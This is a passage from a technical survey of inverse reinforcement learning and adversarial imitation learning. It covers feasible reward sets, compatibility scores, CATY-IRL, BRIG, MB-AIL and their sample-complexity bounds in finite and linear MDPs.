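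Kim and colleagues also allow some tolerance. They assign each of several imperfect demonstrators a maximum shortfall and keep only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within its limit. If the limits are correct and small, and some mixture of the demonstrators has nearly the same occupancy measure as an optimal policy, that policy is nearly optimal under every reward they keep. Bob's odd turn changes his occupancy measure by only two millionths in total, so it barely affects this guarantee. But their theory covers finitely many states and starts from exact occupancy measures, so it doesn't establish how many demonstrations a learner would need.

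Adding imperfect experts does not remove the dependence on the number of states, S, in finite environments either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) studies one optimal expert alongside others with known shortfalls, and gives a lower bound that still grows in proportion to S.

The original result also holds for broader classes of environment. Researchers often describe these classes by complexity measures such as the Bellman rank and the eluder dimension, and Lazzati and colleagues point out that the classes where these measures are low include the linear MDPs. An algorithm that worked for every environment in such a class would therefore have to work at the junctions too. The same reasoning applies to linear Bellman completeness and linear Qπ-realizability.

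Linear mixture MDPs need a separate argument, which Lazzati and colleagues sketch. These models put no structure on the reward, so the learner can infer nothing from the expert's action in one state about which action has the higher reward in another. The learner again has to query every state.

### When the learner knows the expert's policy

The dependence on S disappears if the learner knows what the expert does in every state, and which states the expert visits. For this case, Lazzati and colleagues give an algorithm that needs at most about

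H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε²

episodes in a linear MDP, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features. It explores without a reward, estimates the transitions by least squares, and defines its output as every linear reward under which the expert's actions are optimal in the estimated environment.

Nobody can run this algorithm as written, partly because its output is an infinite set. It is still useful because it shows that the difficulty lies in learning the expert's choices. Once those are known, features that fit the dynamics make the feasible set learnable from a number of samples that doesn't depend on S. Assuming they are known is reasonable if the expert is a computer program whose code the learner can inspect, but for a human driver, learning them is most of the problem.

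### A set that changes with a single action

The lower bound depends on a strict definition of success. Under θ = 1, Bob loses only a millionth of the available reward, so "Bob likes turning left" is, for practical purposes, an excellent explanation of his driving. Yet the feasible set excludes it, just as it excludes "Bob hates turning left". Lazzati and colleagues call the feasible set "unstable" for this reason. A graded measure of how well a reward explains the expert avoids this all-or-nothing cutoff.

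The set can also shrink to the zero reward alone even when the expert behaves consistently. In another of the paper's examples, a single feature marks the first action in one state and the second action in the other. If the expert takes the first action in both states, only the zero reward explains the behaviour, because the designer's feature describes the two states in opposite ways.

A reward in a linear MDP is feasible when the weights of its optimal Q-function rank the expert's action first in every state the expert visits. Lazzati and colleagues also propose a shortcut, which is to pool the features of all the expert's actions and those of all the rejected actions, and conclude that only the zero reward is feasible if no hyperplane separates the two pools at any stage. This can give the wrong answer because it compares actions across states, while feasibility depends only on comparisons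 within each state. Suppose the expert chooses a feature value of 1/3 over 0 in one state and 1 over 2/3 in another. No threshold separates {1/3, 1} from {0, 2/3}, yet a reward equal to the feature explains both choices.

Errors in the estimated dynamics are less harmful, provided the reward is flexible enough to compensate for them. Metelli and colleagues prove that if only the reward's range is restricted, a small error in the transition probabilities changes the feasible set only slightly. They also show that this can fail if the reward may depend only on the state. Suppose an expert chooses a road that leads to state X with probability 0.51 and to state Y otherwise, rather than a road that leads to each with probability 0.5. X must then be worth at least as much as Y. If the learner estimates the first probability as 0.49, it will infer that Y is worth at least as much as X, and the estimated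 feasible set will be far from the true one.

Features that fit the dynamics prevent this reversal. In a linear MDP, a small change in the transitions changes the expected next value by an amount that is linear in the features, so a small change in the reward weights can cancel it. This is why the known-policy algorithm works. A small change in the weights cannot cancel an error about the expert's action in the same way, because that error changes which inequalities the reward must satisfy.

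A natural remedy is to assume some smoothness, so that the learner can infer the expert's choice in one state from its choice in a nearby one. Lazzati and colleagues show that it helps to require the features of the expert's chosen action to change slowly from state to state. If left and right have clearly different features, the expert can't turn left at one junction and right at another nearby, so the learner needs only one query to know its choice at all the nearby junctions. Requiring only that nearby states have similar features doesn't help, because the features are already the same at every junction. Lazzati and colleagues' assumption restricts the expert, though, and it rules out a driver who turns left at one junction and right at the next for good reason.

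### What a minimum gap repairs

Bob is optimal only if he is indifferent between left and right. If the learner could rule out θ = 0, a single query would reveal the driver's choice at every junction. But excluding the zero reward isn't enough in general. If we add one more junction with its own feature, where the driver has a real preference, the total reward is no longer zero even if Bob is indifferent everywhere else, so the original difficulty returns.

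A stronger assumption is that, in every state, the Q-value of the expert's action exceeds that of every alternative by at least some β > 0. With two actions, the difference between their Q-values is w·x, where x is the difference between their features and w is the weight vector of the optimal Q-function. If the values of x in two states are within β/‖w‖ of each other, w·x differs by at most β between those states. Switching actions would require a difference of at least 2β, so the expert must take the same action in both. One query per group of similar states is therefore enough to learn the expert's actions. The number of groups can grow exponentially with the number of features, but it has an upper bound that doesn't depend on S.

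A gap also helps a learner who wants just one reward. Komanduru and Honorio show in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that if the gap is β and the error in the estimated transitions is at most β/2, the reward their method returns still makes the expert optimal in the true environment. The number of trajectories sufficient for this guarantee grows as 1/β². *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (2021) reports experiments in which β also strongly affected how many samples the method needed.

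But without features to link the states, the number of samples needed still depends on the number of states, S, even when there is a gap. *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a lower bound of order S log S for finite environments, and its hard cases have a gap.

Requiring every candidate reward to have the gap can even make the feasible set more sensitive to estimation errors. In an example from Metelli and colleagues, the expert's action leads to a good state with probability slightly above ½, and the alternative does so with probability exactly ½. With a probability of 0.51 and 101 stages, the largest possible gap is 4, of which immediate rewards supply 2 and the small advantage in probability, repeated over the remaining 100 stages, supplies the other 2. If the learner requires a gap of 4 but estimates the probability at 0.5, no reward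 qualifies, so the estimated set is empty. The example is extreme because immediate rewards alone could supply any gap up to 2.

Demonstrations from an optimal expert can't establish that a gap exists, because they show which action the expert took but not how much better it was than the alternatives. In traffic, where two lanes are often almost equally good, a large gap in every state is unlikely.

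## Testing candidate rewards instead of listing them

A graded alternative to the feasible set is the expert's shortfall under a reward r, which Lazzati and colleagues call the non-compatibility of r:

C(r) = J*(r) − Jᴱ(r),

where Jᴱ(r) is the expert's return under r. This score is zero exactly when r is in the feasible set.

Suppose an expert can eat a muffin, a cake or a soup, and eats the muffin. The reward r₁ gives 0.99 to the muffin, 1 to the cake and 0 to the soup. The reward r₂ is the same except that it gives 0 to the muffin. The feasible set excludes both rewards because both rank the cake first. But C(r₁) = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 and C(r₂) = 1 − 0 = 1, so r₁ explains the expert's choice almost perfectly, while r₂ explains it poorly.

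The score depends only on how good the expert's choice is under the candidate reward. If we swap the values of cake and soup in r₁, the score stays at 0.01 even though the new reward ranks soup above cake. Seeing the expert eat the muffin doesn't tell us which of the other two it prefers.

Sometimes the designer knows that the expert falls short of the optimum by an amount between L and U. The score is then the distance from J*(r) − Jᴱ(r) to the interval [L, U], which is zero when the difference lies inside the interval. With L = 0.2 and U = 0.5, r₁ scores 0.19 and r₂ scores 0.5. The score for r₁ is above zero because the expert falls short by less than L under that reward.

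### Why one odd turn no longer matters

Ann turns left at all S junctions, and Bob turns left at all but one. The reward is θ for a left turn and 0 for a right turn, and each journey starts at a junction picked uniformly at random. If θ is positive, Ann scores 0 and Bob scores θ/S. If θ is negative, Ann scores |θ| and Bob scores |θ|(S − 1)/S. Their scores therefore never differ by more than 1/S.

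Mistaking Bob for Ann ruins an estimate of the feasible set but barely affects the score. The learner only needs the share of left turns, because Jᴱ is θ times that share and J* is the larger of θ and 0. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average is far from its expectation, 185 demonstrations are enough to estimate the score to within 0.1 for every θ at once with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of junctions.

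If some junctions are more common starting points than others, Bob's odd turn lowers his score by θ times the probability of starting at that junction. So a turn that affects the score a lot must also appear often in the demonstrations.

### From a score to a verdict

Lazzati and colleagues use the score to recast IRL as a classification problem. The designer supplies a candidate reward r and a threshold Δ, and the algorithm determines whether C(r) ≤ Δ. At Δ = 0, a correct algorithm accepts exactly the rewards in the feasible set, and with a larger Δ it accepts more.

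The algorithm has only an estimate Ĉ(r) of the true score C(r). It succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, Ĉ(r) is within ε of C(r) for every candidate r at once. When the estimates are this accurate, only rewards whose true score is within ε of Δ can be misclassified.

Moving the cutoff for Ĉ(r) lets the designer choose which kind of error to avoid. A cutoff of Δ + ε accepts every reward that qualifies, along with some whose true score is as high as Δ + 2ε. A cutoff of Δ − ε accepts only rewards that qualify, but may reject some with scores above Δ − 2ε.

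### How CATY-IRL computes the score

The algorithm, CATY-IRL (short for "compatibility for IRL"), begins with reward-free exploration. It ignores the demonstrations at this stage and gathers trajectories from which a planner can later compute near-optimal values for any reward. In linear MDPs it uses RFLin, which Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues developed for ordinary reinforcement learning in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022).

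RFLin groups the feature vectors at each stage by how hard they are to reach. The maximum probability of reaching a group under any policy halves from one group to the next, while the uncertainty that RFLin allows doubles. Each group therefore adds about the same amount to the error in a policy's value. This saves episodes because RFLin collects little data about feature vectors that no policy reaches often.

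The designer then supplies a candidate r. CATY-IRL adds up r along each demonstration and averages the totals to get Ĵᴱ(r). It then plans for r on the exploration data, using least-squares value iteration with a bonus for uncertainty, and takes the value of the starting state as Ĵ*(r). It compares the difference between the two estimates with the cutoff.

For example, suppose three demonstrations earn totals of 6, 7 and 8 under r, an average of 7, and the planner returns 7.4. Then Ĉ(r) = 7.4 − 7 = 0.4, so r passes if the cutoff is 0.5. If the expert's shortfall is between L and U, the algorithm uses the distance from 0.4 to that interval instead.

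If each of the two estimates is within ε/2 of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ/2, their difference is within ε of the true difference with probability at least 1 − δ. Testing a new candidate requires new averaging and planning, but no new episodes or demonstrations.

### Where the features help

With a linear reward, the expert's return depends only on the expert's feature expectations ψₕ, which are d averages at each of the H stages. The error in the estimated return is Σ θₕ·(ψ̂ₕ − ψₕ), which is small for every candidate with bounded weights once the estimates ψ̂ₕ are accurate. This half of the method works for any dynamics.

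Estimating J*(r) is harder, because the planner must also estimate the value of actions the expert never took. In a linear MDP, every candidate reward has linear Q-functions, so the planner fits d weights per stage. Exploration only has to cover the d feature directions and can leave most states unvisited.

In the motorway junction example, the features fit the reward but not the dynamics. If exploration tries both roads equally often, the regression estimates the value of each choice at about 0.5, although the motorway is worth 1 and the back road 0. For a driver who takes the motorway, the estimated score is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, even though a true score can't be negative. For a driver who takes the back road, the estimated score is 0.5, but the true score is 1.

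CATY-IRL also works beyond linear MDPs if, for every candidate reward r, some reward-free exploration method can estimate J*(r) to within ε/2 from a reasonable number of episodes, and the average return over a reasonable number of demonstrations is within ε/2 of Jᴱ(r).

Linear rewards with bounded weights meet the condition on demonstrations. The condition on exploration is harder to meet under weaker assumptions such as linear Bellman completeness. Mhammedi and colleagues' method explores without using rewards, but its guarantee is for ordinary reinforcement learning and does not cover every candidate reward at once.

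### How many demonstrations and episodes it takes

Lazzati and colleagues prove the following bounds, up to logarithmic factors. The last two columns give each bound's size at H = 10, d = 10, S = 10⁶ and A = 10, leaving out logarithms and the common factor 1/ε².

| Environment | Demonstrations | Exploration episodes | Demonstrations in the example | Episodes in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
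| Finite, any reward | H³SA log(1/δ)/ε² | H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁶ |
| Finite, linear reward | H³d log(1/δ)/ε² | H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² | 10⁴ | 10¹⁶ |
| Linear MDP | H³d log(1/δ)/ε² | H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² | 10⁴ | 10⁷ |

A linear reward cuts the number of demonstrations by a factor of a million but leaves the number of episodes unchanged. The number of episodes falls only when the features also fit the dynamics, and then it falls by a factor of a billion.

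That factor overstates the improvement at ordinary accuracies. Wagenmaker and colleagues' theorem contains a second term, d^(9/2)H⁶/ε, which the bound for CATY-IRL omits because it grows more slowly as ε shrinks. In the example, this term is about 3 × 10¹⁰/ε and the main term is 10⁷/ε², so the second term is larger unless ε is below about 0.0003. At ε = 0.1, the linear method needs about 3 × 10¹¹ episodes and the finite one needs 10¹⁸. The linear method therefore needs about three million times fewer episodes, but still too many to be practical. These are worst-case guarantees, and Lazzati and colleagues reported no experiments with CATY-IRL when they introduced it.

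Fewer demonstrations are enough when the designer has a short list of candidate rewards. For K candidates, 2H² log(4K/δ)/ε² demonstrations suffice, regardless of the number of states or features. With K = 1,000 candidates, H = 10 stages, ε = 1 and a 5% chance of failure (δ = 0.05), this is about 2,260 demonstrations. In finite environments, if the list is short enough, CATY-IRL can also explore separately for each candidate, which replaces the factor S + log(1/δ) in the number of episodes with K log(K/δ).

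Planning in a linear MDP takes time polynomial in the number of features, actions and recorded transitions. For a stage with N recorded transitions, A actions and d features, RFLin's planner takes on the order of NAd² + d³ steps. Most of that time is spent computing the value and bonus of every next action for each transition. The number of states does not appear in this formula, but N is large when the sample bounds are large, and the planner must process the data again for each candidate reward.

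### Which bounds are optimal

In finite environments, the number of exploration episodes is optimal up to logarithmic factors when the algorithm must handle every possible reward. Lazzati and colleagues prove this with two families of hard environments.

In one family, the expert's first action leads to a state it never leaves, so the demonstrations contain no information about the rest of the environment. There, the agent reaches a rewarding state with probability ½, except that one action at one stage may raise this probability slightly. If that action exists, J* is higher by 2ε. No estimate can be within ε of both possible values, so the algorithm has to search for the action.

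The number of demonstrations is probably higher than necessary. For deterministic experts in finite environments, Lazzati and colleagues point to an existing technique that could reduce it from order SAH³ to order SH^(3/2), ignoring factors in ε and δ.

They have no matching lower bound on exploration for linear MDPs, but they conjecture that the factor d² is unavoidable. They base this on a proof by Wagenmaker and colleagues that even finding a good policy for one known reward requires on the order of d²H²/ε² episodes. The dependence on the horizon could still improve, since the upper bound contains H⁵.

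Wagenmaker and colleagues' result also explains why testing many rewards is feasible in linear MDPs. In finite environments, preparing for every reward takes about S times as many episodes as preparing for one. In linear MDPs, both take the same number of episodes in the worst case, up to factors of H.

### Rewards that pass for the wrong reason

The zero reward always passes the test for an optimal expert, and so do rewards close to it. With ten stages and Δ = 0.1, every reward whose entries are within 0.005 of zero passes, because any two policies' returns then differ by at most 0.1. Some of these rewards reverse all of the expert's preferences. A known minimum shortfall L > 0 would help, because the zero reward would then score L and fail at any threshold below L.

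Rescaling causes a related problem. Dividing r₂ by 100 doesn't change how it ranks policies, but lowers its score from 1 to 0.01, the same as r₁'s. Lazzati and colleagues answer that scores are comparable only between rewards on the same scale. In some problems the environment gives a measurable reward, so a shortfall of a given size has a definite meaning. In others the reward only represents an order of preference, and the designer can make any policy nearly optimal by shrinking the reward enough.

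Another possible measure, for non-negative rewards, is the ratio Jᴱ(r)/J*(r). Rescaling the reward doesn't affect this ratio, but adding a constant does. If we divide r₂ by 100 and add 0.99 to every entry, the muffin and soup are each worth 0.99 and the cake is worth 1. The ratio then rises from 0 to 0.99, the same as for r₁.

Rescaling and shifting the reward can turn any pair of unequal returns into any other pair in the same order. A measure that is based only on the expert's return Jᴱ and the optimal return J*, and is unaffected by both changes, can therefore show only whether the expert is optimal, which is too little to be useful.

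We can avoid this limit by dividing C(r) by the difference between the highest and lowest achievable returns. Rescaling or shifting the reward doesn't change this ratio. It is 0.01 for r₁ and 1 for r₂, however small we make r₂. The lowest return under r equals −J*(−r), so we can estimate it from the same exploration data. However, the ratio is 0/0 for the zero reward, and small estimation errors make it unreliable for nearly constant rewards.

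### Choosing one reward from many

A reward can pass the test and still be bad for planning, even if it makes the expert's policy the only optimal one. If the muffin is worth 0.001 and everything else 0, only the muffin is optimal, but a planner that accepts errors of 0.001 may choose the soup.

Lazzati and colleagues give a sufficient condition for the original environment. If every nearly optimal policy under r has nearly the same occupancy measure as the expert, then these policies also have nearly the same return as the expert under the true reward. The condition works because optimizing r leads the planner to copy the expert, so r provides little guidance when copying is impossible.

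They also prove that no algorithm can always find a reward that predicts the return of every policy, even given the exact dynamics and expert policy. If a policy visits none of the expert's states, some feasible rewards give it a return of 0 and others a return of H, so any single prediction can be wrong by at least H/2. This is consistent with the guarantees of Metelli and colleagues' algorithms for the feasible set, which find a good match for each possible true reward but don't determine which of them is the true one.

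One response is to choose a decision without first settling on a reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose the decision whose worst loss over all compatible rewards is smallest. Suppose the muffins run out and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Always choosing the cake loses 1 if the expert's reward is 1 for the soup and 0 for the cake, and always choosing the soup loses 1 if those rewards are reversed. Tossing a fair coin limits the expected loss to 0.5, and no other rule has a smaller worst case. The remaining loss measures how little the expert's choice of a muffin reveals about whether to choose the cake or the soup.

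Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, uses this idea to estimate how much better one policy is than another. It finds the smallest and largest differences in return that the compatible rewards allow, and reports the midpoint. The error is therefore at most half the gap between the two.

In a small experiment, a simulated user, Alice, values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2 on a three-lane road. The algorithm received one demonstration-based constraint and five comparisons, some between policies and some between trajectories. The compatible rewards allowed differences from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm reported the midpoint, 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. The true difference was 0.39. Picking an arbitrary compatible reward could have given an error of up to 1.64.

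Rob-ReL accepts demonstrations from experts with a shortfall of at most t, so it searches among rewards with C(r) ≤ t. C is convex in r because J* is the maximum of functions that are linear in r and Jᴱ is linear. This convexity makes the search manageable. The guarantee requires some reward to strictly satisfy every constraint. That is impossible at t = 0 because C is never negative, so the designer must set t above 0 even for an expert who seems perfect. The sample bounds cover only finite environments and grow with S².

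Another proposal from 2025 uses reward centroids, which are averages over a bounded part of the feasible set. Returns are linear in the reward, so a policy's average return over those rewards equals its return under their centroid. Solving a single planning problem therefore finds the policy with the highest average return. The resulting policy depends on how the designer bounds the set and weights the rewards in it, whereas the worst-case rule needs no weights. When the choice is between cake and soup, a symmetric average gives both the same value, so it provides no basis for choosing.

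Demonstrations in a second environment can rule out more rewards. Suppose a driver chooses the motorway on one trip. On a later trip, a closure means that both choices lead to the back road, and the driver turns directly onto it. A reward of 0.5 for choosing the motorway scores 0 on the first trip and 0.5 on the second, but a reward of 0.5 for being on the motorway scores 0 on both. Lazzati and colleagues suggest keeping only rewards whose largest score across the environments is small.

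### When the learner cannot explore

CATY-IRL needs to take actions in the environment to collect data, which may be unsafe on a public road. The alternative is a fixed dataset of trajectories recorded from the expert or another driver, but even an infinitely large one may not be enough to determine C(r).

Suppose every recorded driver, including the expert, takes the back road. The candidate reward is 1 for being on the motorway at the next stage and 0 otherwise. If the turn towards the motorway leads there, the expert has missed a reward of 1, so C(r) = 1. If a closure diverts that turn to the back road, C(r) = 0. The recordings are the same in both cases, so any single estimate of C(r) is wrong by at least ½ in one of them.

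Lazzati and colleagues therefore replace C(r) with a best-case and a worst-case score, taken over all dynamics that agree with the recorded part of the environment. In the example these are 0 and 1. A reward fails if its best-case score is high and passes if its worst-case score is low, whatever the missing transitions are. If only the best-case score is low, the data are not enough to decide whether the reward passes.

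The offline algorithm, CATY-OFF-IRL, averages r over the demonstrations as before and then plans twice. For recorded actions, it uses the observed frequencies of the next states. For an action not recorded in a given state, it uses the least valuable next state in one plan and the most valuable in the other. It then subtracts the expert's return from each plan's optimal return to get the two scores.

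The worst-case score can be too strict. Suppose an expert gives up an immediate reward of 0.1 to reach a state worth 1. If the rejected action could also lead to that state, it would be worth 1.1, so the worst-case score is 0.1. When the only data come from a deterministic expert, a reward has a worst-case score of zero only if the expert always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Requiring a score of zero therefore rules out explanations in which the expert sacrifices something now for a later gain. A threshold of 0.1 would accept the reward in this example, but it would also accept worse explanations.

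CATY-OFF-IRL works only in finite environments. To handle every reward, it needs about

H⁴ log(1/δ)(S + log(1/δ))/(ε²ρ_min)

recorded trajectories, up to further logarithmic factors, where ρ_min is the smallest nonzero probability with which the recorded policy visits any state-action pair at any stage. If that policy spreads its visits evenly over ten million pairs, 1/ρ_min is ten million, so the bound grows with the number of pairs again. Planning takes on the order of HS²A steps.

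Features that fit the dynamics could reduce how much remains unknown. In a linear MDP, if the features of an untried action are a weighted sum of the features of recorded actions at the same stage, its next-state distribution is the same weighted sum of their next-state distributions. The data can then determine where the untried action leads. Lazzati and colleagues' best-case and worst-case scores don't use this relationship because they treat every unvisited state-action pair as unknown. The researchers leave a version for linear MDPs to future work. It would have to measure how well the recordings cover the feature directions.

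## Learning a reward and a policy by interacting with the environment

CATY-IRL scores rewards that a designer supplies, but it doesn't produce a policy. Many apprenticeship learning algorithms search for a reward and a policy together, by treating the problem as a game between two players. The reward player picks weights θ under which the expert outperforms the learner by as much as possible, and the policy player changes the learner's policy π to earn more under those weights. With a linear reward, the payoff to the reward player is

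J(πᴱ; θ) − J(π; θ) = θ·(μ(πᴱ) − μ(π)),

where μ(π) holds the feature expectations of π. A policy that keeps this payoff small for every allowed θ therefore does nearly as well as the expert under the unknown true weights.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm is a version of this game in which each round requires solving a full planning problem. GAIL, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon published in 2016, uses a neural network in place of the linear reward. Researchers now call the general approach adversarial imitation learning.

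Suppose the expert is a driver who takes the motorway on 70% of trips and the back road on the rest. The only feature is 1 for the motorway and 0 for the back road. If the learner always takes the motorway, the payoff is θ × (0.7 − 1) = −0.3θ, so the reward player lowers θ until it is negative and the policy player switches to the back road. The payoff is now 0.7θ, so the reward player raises θ until the learner switches back. The learner keeps switching, but takes the motorway in about 70% of rounds, because each motorway round lowers θ by 0.3 of a step and each back-road round raises it by 0.7 of a step. Choosing one of the past policies at random therefore reproduces the expert's average behaviour, and many of these algorithms output a policy chosen this way.

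### One round in a linear MDP

Viano, Skoulakis and Cevher (2024), in *Imitation Learning in Discounted Linear MDP without exploration assumptions*, introduce BRIG, which plays this game in linear MDPs with a finite horizon. It first averages the expert's features at each stage over the demonstrations to get an estimate ψ̂ₕ. With their costs rewritten as rewards, each round then has four steps:

1. Run the current policy for one episode and add the transitions to the data.
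2. Move the weights a small step towards the expert's features and away from the learner's, replacing θₕ with θₕ + α(ψ̂ₕ − φ(sₕ,aₕ)), where α is the step size. If the result lies outside the allowed set of weights, take the nearest point in the set.
3. Starting from the last stage, use least squares to find the vₕ for which φ(s,a)·vₕ best predicts the next state's value Vₕ₊₁(s′) across all recorded transitions. Then set Qₕ(s,a) = φ(s,a)·(θₕ + vₕ) + β√(φ(s,a)ᵀΛₕ⁻¹φ(s,a)), cut off at the largest and smallest possible returns.
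4. In every state, choose the action with the highest Qₕ, and use that value as Vₕ(s) when fitting the stage before.

The last term of Qₕ is the usual exploration bonus for linear MDPs, scaled by β. In this term, Λₕ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the transitions recorded at stage h. As an example of the weight update, suppose the expert's average features at some stage are (0.7, 0.3), the learner's latest features are (1, 0) and α = 0.1. The weights at that stage then change by (−0.03, 0.03).

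The policy player sees the new weights before it moves. This order matters because a greedy policy puts all its probability on one action, and a reward player that moved second could make that action the wrong one in every round. ILARL, another algorithm from the same paper, updates its policy using the previous round's weights, so it has to change the policy gradually. In finite-horizon problems, ILARL needs about H⁶d³ log A/ε⁴ episodes, compared with H⁴d³/ε² for BRIG. With H = 10, A = 10 and ε = 1, that is about 230 times as many, ignoring constants.

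### What the features save

Because the dynamics are linear in the features, step 3 only has to fit d numbers per stage, whatever θ the reward player picks.

The learner can also reuse its old data when θ changes, because the new θ changes the labels in the regression but not the recorded transitions, the matrix Λₕ or the bonus. Otherwise, the learner might have to explore again for each reward, and BRIG tries K rewards, one per episode. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, reuse old transitions in the same way with general function classes, assuming a form of Bellman completeness that covers every reward in the class.

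The algorithm still requires considerable computation. In round k it relabels k transitions per stage, so the total over K rounds grows as K². But no round requires a pass over all states.

The method fails at the motorway junction, where both choices have the same features. Step 3 gives them the same Q-value and bonus under every θ. If the expert takes the motorway, the reward player raises the motorway's weight, but the two Q-values stay equal and don't show which choice leads there. If the policy player breaks ties in favour of the back road, it will always take the back road.

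### Where the remaining error comes from

Let θ* be the true weights and let Δₖ = μ(πᴱ) − μ(πₖ) be the difference in feature expectations in round k. The learner's average shortfall over K rounds is

(1/K) Σ θ*·Δₖ = (1/K) Σ θₖ·Δₖ + (1/K) Σ (θ* − θₖ)·Δₖ.

The sum of θₖ·Δₖ is the policy player's regret, the amount by which the expert outperforms the learner under the rewards chosen during the game. The sum of (θ* − θₖ)·Δₖ is the reward player's regret, the amount by which its payoff would have been higher if it had always chosen the true weights θ*.

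The reward player never sees Δₖ itself. It sees an estimate Δ̂ₖ from the demonstrations and the learner's latest episode, so its regret splits again:

Σ (θ* − θₖ)·Δₖ = Σ (θ* − θₖ)·Δ̂ₖ + Σ (θ* − θₖ)·(Δₖ − Δ̂ₖ).

Small gradient steps keep the sum with Δ̂ₖ to order √K, so its average shrinks as 1/√K. The sum with Δₖ − Δ̂ₖ contains the estimation errors. Errors from the learner's episodes average out because each round uses a new episode, but errors from the demonstrations remain because every round uses the same ones. If the weights at each stage have length at most 1, the demonstrations add at most 2 Σ‖ψ̂ₕ − ψₕ‖ to the average shortfall, where ψₕ is the expert's true average.

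More interaction reduces both players' regret but not the demonstration error, which shrinks only with more demonstrations. For BRIG, 2H²d log(2d/δ)/ε² demonstrations suffice to reduce this error to order ε. With H = 10, d = 10, ε = 1 and a 5% chance of failure, that is about 12,000 demonstrations. The bound on interaction is about 10 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

This derivation does not require the expert to be optimal. The learner is trained only to match the expert's return, so a mediocre expert may produce a mediocre learner.

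### Why the weights are not the expert's reward

The guarantee covers the learned policy's return and does not imply that the algorithm has recovered the expert's reward. Once the learner matches the expert's feature expectations, the payoff is zero for every θ, so it no longer distinguishes the true weights from any others.

The average weights θ̄ pass the test from the previous section. The regret of BRIG's policy player is relative to the best policy for each round's reward, and the reward player's regret is relative to every allowed θ, including zero. If their average regrets are at most ε₁ and ε₂ respectively, then C(θ̄) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂, because J* is convex in the weights. But the zero reward also passes this test. In the motorway example, θ fluctuates around zero, the only value that makes a driver with a 70% habit exactly optimal. If the driver prefers the motorway but sometimes misses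 the turning, the weights won't show that preference.

Some methods leave out the reward. Among weights of length at most 1, the reward player's best choice points in the direction of μ(πᴱ) − μ(π), and its payoff is the length of that vector, so a learner can reduce the length directly. Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025) do this by policy gradient in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*. They report that their method can learn control tasks from a single demonstration, without seeing the expert's actions.

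### Published rates

In *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025) put many published bounds on a common scale where the total return is at most 1, so ε is a fraction of the maximum. The table uses their scale and omits logarithmic factors in H, 1/ε and 1/δ. MB-AIL is Li, Zhou and Zhang's algorithm, and MB-TAIL, OGAIL and OPT-AIL are earlier algorithms from other groups. N_R, N_Q and N_P are the numbers of candidate rewards, Q-functions and transition models. The dimension d_E measures how hard the class is to explore, and its definition varies between methods.

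| Environment | Method | Demonstrations | Episodes of interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite, deterministic expert | MB-TAIL | √H·S/ε | HS²A/ε² |
| Linear MDP | BRIG | d/ε² | H²d³/ε² |
| Linear mixture MDP | OGAIL | Hd²/ε² | H²d³/ε² |
| General classes | OPT-AIL | log N_R/ε² | H²d_E log(N_R N_Q)/ε² |
| General classes | MB-AIL | σ_E² log N_R/ε² | σ²d_E log N_P/ε² |

OGAIL's bound on the number of demonstrations is Hd times larger than BRIG's, or 100 times larger when H = d = 10. MB-AIL also covers linear mixture MDPs, and its bound doesn't have this extra factor, so the factor doesn't mean that these MDPs are harder to imitate in.

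The bounds for MB-AIL are "second-order", meaning that they depend on the variance of the return. Here σ_E² is the largest variance of the expert's return under any candidate reward, and σ² is the largest variance when the learner's policies are included too. The full bound on demonstrations is σ_E² log N_R/ε² + log N_R/ε. With log N_R = 10 and ε = 0.01, the first term is 25,000 when σ_E² has its maximum value of 0.25, but only 1,000 when σ_E² is 0.01. The second term is 1,000 in both cases. If the expert and the environment are both deterministic, the first term is zero, but the bound on interaction still contains a 1/ε² term because the reward player's regret doesn't depend on the variance.

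To plan, MB-AIL keeps every transition model that fits the data almost as well as the best one. It then picks the pair of policy and model with the highest predicted return. The theory assumes a subroutine that can do this. Li and colleagues tested a neural-network version with 64 demonstrations on three simulated robots. On Humanoid it averaged a return of 5,816, compared with 5,885 for the expert, 2,014 for OPT-AIL and 1,614 for GAIL. On Walker2d it did slightly worse than OPT-AIL (4,170 against 4,238), and on Hopper the two were almost equal. Each average covers only three random seeds.

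They also prove lower bounds of order σ²/ε² on the number of demonstrations N and σ²(log N_P)² exp(−N)/ε² on the number of episodes. The bound on episodes is weak unless there are very few demonstrations, since exp(−N) is about two billionths at N = 20.

Interaction doesn't always reduce the number of demonstrations needed. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the expert's actions without interaction. If the expert is deterministic but the environment is random, behavioural cloning's bound on demonstrations grows as 1/ε, whereas MB-AIL's grows as 1/ε². MB-AIL has to estimate how often the expert reaches each situation, and the environment's randomness makes this harder. MB-AIL has the advantage when there are far fewer candidate rewards than candidate policies, and with only one candidate reward it needs no demonstrations.

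*Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) uses the same split between the two players for general classes. Apart from the demonstration error, its regret grows as T^(2/3) over T episodes, so reaching an average regret of ε takes about 1/ε³ episodes.

Discounted problems have no last stage to plan back from, so each round builds on the previous round's value estimates. An abrupt change of policy makes those estimates unreliable, which rules out BRIG's greedy updates. ILARL instead updates the policy gradually and needs about d³/((1−γ)⁸ε⁴) interactions. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025) improved the dependence on accuracy to 1/ε². Its planner adds a bonus and also treats poorly explored actions as if they may lead to an imaginary state with the maximum reward.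 This second step keeps the value estimates bounded.

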